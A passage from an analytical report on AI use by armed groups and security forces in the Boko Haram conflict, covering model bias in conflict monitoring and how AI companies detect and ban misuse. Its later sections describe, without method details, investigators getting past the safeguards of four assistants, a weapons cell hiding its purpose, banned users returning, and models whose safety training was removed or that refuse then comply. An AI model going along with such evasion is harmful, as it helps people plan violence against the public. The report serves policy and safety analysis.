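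The group easily noticed and diagnosed the problem because everybody could see the trench. It already had motorcycles, so there was little to obtain. The chatbot helped turn an idea from a film into something the fighters could try, probably within minutes. Nearly all of the losses came in training. If nobody else took part, 26 men practiced and about seven in ten died.

The former fighter said that AI had spared the group deadly trial and error, but he was evidently not describing this case. The chatbot gave the group explicit knowledge, but fighters died acquiring the tacit knowledge. The chatbot may even have made things worse, if a confident answer persuaded commanders to try a stunt they would otherwise have dismissed. But leaders who already send men on suicide attacks may have considered 18 deaths acceptable.

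Spreading the method would also have been hard. ISS Today reports that a Boko Haram field commander has around 400 fighters, so eight riders would be about 2 percent of one commander's force. Other units given a written account of the method would still have lost men practicing it, and the skill would have disappeared if those eight riders had died in the next attack.

RAND's researchers argue that a defense should be judged partly by what the other side must give up to overcome it. By that standard, the army's trench was worth digging even if ISWAP eventually crossed it, because the group lost 18 men to it.

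The outcome of the later assault is uncertain. Juelich's interviewee did not give a precise date. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026), the editor tentatively links the assault to an attack on the town of Kukawa on November 25, 2024, in which fighters on motorcycles crossed trenches. A Nigerian news report from that time does not mention AI, and in its headline the state governor praises the army for decisively defeating Boko Haram. If it was the same attack, ISWAP may have lost 18 men while learning to cross trenches and still lost the battle. But either account could be biased, since a governor has reasons to claim a victory and a former commander has reasons to remember a clever plan as a success.

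### Reading captured material

Security forces have to go through the same steps as armed groups but have much more to read. A language model can translate and summarize captured documents and pick out names, places and dates far faster than analysts can.

A model that sorts captured documents will make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how its results are used. Suppose soldiers capture 10,000 documents, of which 100 are important. A model finds 90 of the important ones and wrongly flags 495 of the rest (5 percent). Analysts then have 585 documents to read instead of 10,000. They will miss ten important documents, and only about 15 percent of what they read will be useful, but they may finish in a week instead of months.

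The same error rates would be disastrous if the army used the model to pick out people. Among 10,000 villagers, 100 of whom belong to an armed group, the model would flag 90 members and 495 innocent people. Detaining them all would turn many families against the army, which depends on those families for information. AI is therefore safest for security forces to use when a person checks each result before anyone acts on it.

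### Monitoring a conflict

Armies, aid agencies and researchers also want to use AI to track events across a whole country by having models read incident reports and sort them by type. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested how well models do this on 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The events came from ACLED, a database whose staff classify reports of political violence by hand. The models had to classify each event as a battle, an explosion, a protest, a riot, violence against civilians or a "strategic development", such as an arrest or an agreement.

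Four small general-purpose models agreed with ACLED on 65 to 79 percent of the Nigerian events and 62 to 70 percent of the Cameroonian ones. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED agreed on 94 to 97 percent. The improvement is large, but a model trained on ACLED's judgments would probably agree with them even where ACLED is wrong.

Gemma, one of the general models, classified 18.29 percent of battles as violence against civilians but never classified violence against civilians as a battle. The specially trained models made these two mistakes about equally often, but in Nigeria they were 36.5 percent more likely to treat violence as legitimate when state forces committed it than when other armed groups did, even in the same tactical circumstances.

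If soldiers shoot civilians and the software counts the shooting as a battle, commanders will see more fighting with insurgents and miss that their own troops are driving people toward the insurgency. Software with this bias would reinforce the kind of competency trap that Kenney describes, because it would hide evidence that a method is failing.

Adding a phrase that made one side sound illegitimate also changed up to 34.2 percent of the general models' answers for Nigeria and 66.7 percent for Cameroon. Army press releases and insurgent propaganda are full of such phrases, so either side could distort the models' answers without meaning to. The reasons a model gave for a changed answer were often misleading, so an analyst could not rely on them to catch the error.

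The general models in this test have between three and seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the best assistants, which would almost certainly do better. But an army could run a small model on its own computers at a remote base, without sending secret reports to a foreign company.

### Sharing lessons between units

Armies have long tried to learn systematically. The US Army set up its Center for Army Lessons Learned in 1985 to collect observations from units, analyze them and share the results across the Army. American soldiers also hold after-action reviews, in which they discuss what they meant to do, what happened and why. The usual complaint about such systems is that nobody reads the archived lessons, so each new unit repeats the last one's mistakes.

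An assistant that can search such an archive could help with that. A lieutenant about to take over a stretch of road could ask what has happened there before, instead of looking through hundreds of reports. This would resemble the assistant that helped support workers much more than anything Boko Haram's former members have described. Armies have the recorded cases such an assistant needs, and soldiers can write reports without fearing that the reports will be used to imprison them.

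Officers may still soften their reports to protect their chances of promotion, for example after a patrol walks into an ambush. If many do so, an AI assistant will pass on the softened version. Even honest reports go out of date. An archive from Iraq in 2005 would contain good advice on the bombs used that year, but the advice might not apply to later ones.

Secrecy also slows armies, although an army that shares a lesson mostly risks a leak, not arrests as a cell does. To limit leaks, armies classify reports, which keeps them from many of the people who need them. Politics is another barrier. Boko Haram moves across the borders of Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, but in 2025 Niger withdrew from the joint force through which the four armies fought it. AI can translate between the French and English those armies use, but their governments still have to agree to share information.

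The African Union has adopted a continental AI strategy that names security as a priority, but GNET notes that little research examines how the strategy could guide the use of AI against terrorism. African countries that face some of the most active armed groups therefore have little guidance on using AI against them.

### What officers lose by relying on AI

Many officers would probably like an assistant to write their plans. President Eisenhower, a former general, said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." People who have worked through a plan themselves know why each part is there and can change it when something goes wrong. An officer who gets a finished plan from a chatbot misses that preparation. The experiments in which people practiced with AI and then did worse without it are consistent with this, though none involved soldiers planning operations.

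Assistants also tend to miss small but important changes. In 2025 Google's AI search tool told a user that "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" contains every letter of the alphabet. The tool had recognized the familiar sentence, which ends in "dog" and does contain every letter, but overlooked the changed word. The version with "cat" has no "d" or "g". Newer models are much less likely to make this mistake, but intelligence analysts spend much of the day looking for this kind of difference, such as an attack that resembles the last ten except in one detail.

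A model can also fail when it is used in a new place. American researchers trained software to find buildings and road junctions in satellite images, and a version trained on images of Europe performed very badly in North Africa. Unless somebody checks for this problem beforehand, an army may discover it only during operations.

Commanders want to know how sure their analysts are, but a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without a reliable estimate of its accuracy. Armed groups have the same problem, though armies act on a larger scale. A faction that follows bad advice may lose 18 fighters, while an army may attack the wrong village.

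### Buying things slowly

Governments have begun to buy AI quickly. In December 2025, about three years after the release of ChatGPT, the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Boko Haram's training sessions began within about one year of ChatGPT's release. Part of the department's delay was reasonable, since an army has to protect its secrets and insurgents with a few laptops have less to check. Armies, like armed groups, also become dependent on the companies that supply the models, but armies have contracts with those companies.

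Security forces, however, are delayed more by procurement and training than by access to AI. An army that learns how to stop a new kind of drone still has to find the money, choose a supplier, test the equipment, deliver it and train soldiers to use it. Public procurement is slow partly because its rules are meant to prevent waste and corruption. An armed group can buy a new drone from a shop without going through this process.

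### Which side gains more

The worked example can be extended to both sides. Suppose a group needs G days to answer a new defense, and the security forces need S days to answer the group's new method. Each answer works completely until the other side has found its own. The defense is then effective for this share of the time:

G / (G + S)

If security forces take 60 days to counter a new tactic and the armed group takes 60 days to get around the countermeasure, the defense works half the time. If AI speeds up both sides by the same percentage, the cycles get shorter but the defense still works half the time. AI favors the side whose cycle it shortens by the larger percentage.

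An assistant that halves the time a group spends diagnosing problems and spreading solutions shortens the group's cycle from 60 days to 50, or by 17 percent. Two hypothetical armies each spend 30 days working out what the group has done, but one then needs 30 days to buy and deliver equipment, while the other needs 150. If AI halves the time each army spends on analysis, the faster army's cycle falls from 60 days to 45, or by 25 percent, and the slower army's falls from 180 to 165, or by only 8 percent.

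| | Defense works without AI | Defense works when both sides use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick army | 50% of the time | 53% of the time |
| Slow army | 25% of the time | 23% of the time |

With the same technology, the quick army does slightly better and the slow army slightly worse. These changes are far smaller than the difference between the two armies. A slow army that cut its procurement time from 150 days to 60 would have an effective defense 40 percent of the time without using AI.

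The calculation leaves out the people and money each side loses in each round. Faster rounds use up more of both per year, and the side with less may have to stop, even if it can always find an answer to the other's latest change. A group that loses 18 men for each new idea can't develop many. States usually have more people and money, which is one reason most armed groups eventually lose. In Iraq, though, the insurgents' bombs were cheap, while the vehicles that protected soldiers cost tens of billions of dollars.

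Armed groups will probably gain most from AI where a problem has a general solution that needs only cheap goods and little practice, and where the state takes months to react. Security forces will probably gain most where they have more information than they can read and can act on it quickly. For example, they can arrest someone named in a captured file without buying anything new.

That makes the weakest states the most likely to lose. In Samuel's account, the Nigerian army reacts mostly after an attack, so ISWAP chooses when each round begins. With better analysis, the army might learn sooner why a base fell, but that would not supply the soldiers its bases lack.

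## What can AI companies and governments see and stop?

Most popular assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are hosted, meaning the model runs on computers the company controls and every question is sent there. Unlike the publisher of a manual, the company may learn who is using its product and what confuses them, so it can know something about an armed group's current problems that the army fighting the group doesn't. Companies and governments can use this information to interrupt the group's learning if they recognize that the questions come from such a group.

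### What an account reveals

Users normally give an email address or phone number to open an account, and subscribers also give a payment method. The company can see roughly where each connection comes from and can usually read the conversations. Some of this information may be false, but it can still show that several accounts are linked. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, and employees review some of what it flags.

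The company can then refuse a request, close the account or tell the police. A refusal hinders a group little, since the user can ask someone else. Closing the account may hinder it more, because an AI unit that keeps its lessons in its chat history loses them. But a ban also warns the group and stops the company from watching it, so investigators may sometimes prefer to leave the account open. Telling the police can lead to arrests, but only where the police can reach the user.

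Courts can use chatbot conversations as evidence of what somebody asked and when, but they are weaker evidence of what the person meant to do, as with the 18-year-old arrested in Vienna. Many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a company can't look for terrorists without scanning everyone else's conversations too.

### A weapons program in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic does not say whom the cell worked for.

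The safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through, partly because the members hid their purpose and no single conversation showed the whole program. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, they were asking Claude why the test had failed. Researchers have had to piece together how the Provisional IRA diagnosed its failures, but here a company had a written record of a group doing so the same day. Such records could tell researchers more than interviews years later. But a company sees only the questions, not the launch site, and Anthropic had a limited view of the overall program.

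Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into use. It banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built simulation software that runs offline, without Claude. The ban cut off further help, but the cell kept what it had already stored, so it matters how early a company finds a group.

Nobody knows how many similar groups Anthropic missed. In discussing biological research, the company notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated. Monitoring probably catches careless users most easily. Some work also looks ordinary even when examined closely. One Russian buyer of military goods mostly wanted help with price quotes and tender documents. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building attack drones, and the team had used eight of the accounts only for normal freelance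 work.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. No armed group carried out the attack, but it shows how company monitoring can fail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's scanning systems had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, it then referred users only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not found credible or imminent planning. Better scanning would not have helped, because OpenAI already had the conversations and had to decide what they meant.

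The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. After police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, even though the company has a system for catching people who return after a ban for violence.

According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company then told Canadian ministers that it had made its threshold for referring users to police more flexible "several months ago". The change allowed it to refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI said it would have referred the shooter's account under the new rules. If the change came before the shooting, as "several months ago" suggests, OpenAI had evidently not rechecked the accounts it had already banned. Global News asked for the exact date of the change and got no answer. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct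 contact and said it would get better at detecting returning users.

Families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI denies allegations that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province, according to Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

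The province's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum standard for reporting, because companies that set their own thresholds face no consequences for missing them. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, points out that rules restricting who may use chatbots do not tell companies what to do when they detect alarming behavior. Officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. The company would then no longer make the decision itself, but more strangers could read private conversations.

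OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals led to an arrest or whether any concerned an organized group. Lowering the threshold for referrals could also lead police to investigate more people who aren't planning attacks. If one in 50 of those 200 people had been planning an attack, the police could have stopped four attacks, but they would have investigated 196 people who were angry, in distress or writing fiction.

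### Two tests of safeguards

*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They asked two of the assistants about a bombing and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time and had a plan from each assistant in less than 12 hours. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were viable.

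None of the information was new, but GAO explains that the assistants assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. This supports the view that AI speeds up the gathering of explicit knowledge. The test did not cover obtaining materials or practicing, which would take a real group much longer.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tried each assistant only once and did not reveal which one gave which result. The test therefore doesn't show how the companies rank or how often an attempt would succeed. Even if the true success rate were 60 percent, four successes in a row would happen about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the test. ASIS International doubts such assurances, citing a Future of Life Institute study that found AI companies' safety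 commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. But a company can weaken its public commitments and still improve its filters.

The London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a broader but shallower test in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026). It reported that 27 models fully refused 57 percent of requests for help with terrorism. About a third of all answers gave an attacker useful help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. In 15 percent of answers, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.

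These averages are a poor guide to the best-known assistants because 23 of the 27 models tested in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) were open-weight. Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, calls the results a lower bound because the testers asked each question once and never followed up. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 92 per model. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse in three versions each, so the team had little more than one answer per model for each of the 78 combinations. That is enough for an overall picture but not enough to compare two models on one subject.

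Users got help with the same technical request 17 percent or 42 percent of the time, depending on the reason they gave. OpenAI's latest restrictions avoid this problem for questions about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will give less detail about the attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason, so historians, journalists and people who protect public buildings will get less detail too.

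Every request in Tech Against Terrorism's test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. A useful test would also count how often a model refuses legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about blast injuries or a relief worker's question about unexploded bombs.

### Why a network is harder to stop

Both tests examined each assistant separately, but Boko Haram's AI units worked as teams with accounts at several companies. ASIS International reports that they switched between assistants, so they could try another if one refused. If a company banned one member, the others could keep using what the unit had already learned.

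Coaching probably matters even more than spare accounts. A lone user has to find out for himself what an assistant can do, and if the police arrest him, nobody else benefits from what he learned. Juelich's study concludes that the Islamic State has probably given other affiliates similar training. A company could ban every account it finds in northeast Nigeria without affecting anyone the same trainers taught elsewhere.

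However, shared coaching gives the network a common weakness. If everyone has learned the same way around a safeguard, a company that fixes the safeguard stops them all at once, without knowing who they are. The fix works until the trainers find another way and pass it on. This makes AI companies a third party in the adaptation race, and they can change their defenses much faster than an army can equip its bases.

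Banned users can return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve, and the operator was back within days. Its customers were researchers, not fighters, but the case shows how little a ban achieves against an organization that can keep creating accounts.

A company may also struggle to tell an AI unit from a group of people helping each other. Sudan's relief volunteers also shared accounts and did tasks for one another. To a company, that looks a lot like Boko Haram's arrangement, in which a few accounts in a war zone are used for many people's problems and many questions about violence. A rule against shared accounts in conflict zones would affect both groups, but the volunteers have no foreign patron to buy them new subscriptions.

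### Models that nobody watches

None of this monitoring works on an open-weight model that a group runs on its own computer. Hadley notes that this use involves no account, log, terms of service, or provider who could withdraw access. A company can withdraw a hosted model that a government considers dangerous, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

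The safeguards are also easier to remove, because anyone who has the model's files can alter them. Tech Against Terrorism tested two models whose safety training other people had removed. One complied with 89 percent of harmful requests and the other with 100 percent.

Hadley uses this to answer the skeptics Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin. He agrees that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, but thinks a stripped open-weight model fits that description almost perfectly.

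He may underestimate the obstacles. The most capable open-weight models are far too large to run on a home computer, and removing a model's safeguards can make it perform worse. Boko Haram's factions could have tried open-weight models, but they mostly described using hosted ones. Anthropic found a weapons researcher in China who ran his own model on an internal network but still used Claude. Either his own model was not good enough, or he saved it for the work he most wanted to hide.

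A group that can't run a large model itself could pay a stranger to host one with its safeguards removed, but then the stranger can read the group's questions. Criminals have been caught this way before. They used an encrypted phone service called ANOM, which the FBI secretly ran, and the messages it collected led police around the world to arrest more than 800 people in 2021.

Hadley wants developers of open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards before a release and to publish the results. He does not want to ban these models, but if the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer might have to restrict or cancel the release. He also wants companies that rent out computing power to check customers who run models at scale whose safeguards have been removed.

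Testing models before release seems sensible and would cost little compared with training them. Restricting releases would do more harm, because open-weight models also help protect people. Sudan's volunteers, for example, could have run a model on a laptop in their own office and kept the names of the people they helped from a foreign company, though not from soldiers who took the laptop. Rules about future releases would not affect the models that groups can already download.

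### Testing teams and sharing evidence

Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to treat terrorism as a separate category and test for it before each release. Hadley notes that the US government's agreements with AI companies cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, on the assumption that terrorist misuse falls under one of these. Much of what Boko Haram asked about, such as motorcycles and logistics, would not fall under any of them.

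A test of organized misuse would also need a team. Several testers could share notes for a few weeks while the company measured whether each newcomer got results sooner than the last. The company could then change its safeguards and see how much of its progress the team kept. This would measure a learning curve directly, which nobody has done for an armed group. Publishing the details could help attackers, so companies might release only the scores.

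Whether to spend much more on safeguard tests depends on how large the problem is. Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of those people would have died anyway, and the count misses cases that never became public. The Boko Haram conflict alone has killed tens of thousands, mostly before the group had chatbots. On these figures, it is reasonable to spend a small budget on safeguard tests, but not to cut ordinary police work to pay for them.

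Sharing evidence between companies could make bans far more effective. Suppose an AI unit uses six assistants, and each company has a 30 percent chance of catching it in a given month. The chance that all six catch it in the same month is less than one in a thousand (0.3⁶). If the first company to catch the unit could warn the others, and they could find the matching accounts, the unit would have an 88 percent chance of losing all six that month (1 − 0.7⁶).

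Mistakes would spread in the same way. Suppose a relief worker uses assistants from six companies, and each company has a 1 percent chance of wrongly banning him. He has about a 6 percent chance of losing at least one assistant, but he will almost certainly still have others. If the companies copy one another's bans, he has the same 6 percent chance of losing all six at once. Companies should therefore share the evidence behind a ban, so that each can check it, and let users appeal.

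Anthropic already passes some findings to other companies and to governments. The risk of sharing them with a government depends on which government it is. A report about a violent user in Canada goes to a police force that answers to courts. But in a civil war, the authorities may regard journalists, doctors or political opponents as enemies, and a company that hands over their conversations could get them killed. Governments also hold evidence that companies lack, such as captured phones and the testimony of former members. Sharing this evidence would help companies find accounts without reading more private chats, but it might reveal the governments' sources.

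### Going after trainers and AI units

Governments could also concentrate on the people who teach armed groups to use AI. If a trainer teaches 40 people at each session, stopping him before he holds three sessions keeps 120 people from learning. Companies would otherwise have to find those people one by one. Trainers also travel, carry equipment and move money, and police know how to track all of this without scanning ordinary users' conversations.

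However, it works best early because the people the Islamic State has already trained in Nigeria can now train others. Pressure on banks to stop terrorist payments has also led them to cut off charities working in the same places.

Security forces would probably gain more from capturing members of an AI unit than from killing them. But an army that can't reach a camp on the ground may bomb it instead, and the unit's members may be living among families. Research on targeted killing gives little reason to expect such strikes to reliably weaken a group, and they can increase recruitment.

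### A yearly assessment

In February 2025 August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat to the United States from terrorist groups that use generative AI every year. The House passed it in November 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026), but the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026. MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* reported that it was still in the Senate's homeland security committee. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

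In a letter that March, Pfluger (2026) also asked GAO for a separate review of terrorists' use of AI, which he thinks "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". GAO accepted the request but was waiting for staff to become available. The review is meant to cover how federal agencies work with technology companies, so it might show how well they share evidence.

Glazzard and his coauthors warn against this sort of language. They argue that money and time spent countering AI-enabled terrorism are taken from other counterterrorism work, and that public alarm can reinforce itself until governments do something harmful. As an example, they cite the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

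The Act would do far less damage than that. It would take some analysts' time and give nobody new power to read conversations. A careful assessment could even calm people down. But a department whose job is to look for threats has little reason to report that one is small, and a yearly report would produce yearly headlines. The assessments would be more useful if Congress made the department compare what each group can do with AI with what it could already do without it, and name the groups for which it found no difference.
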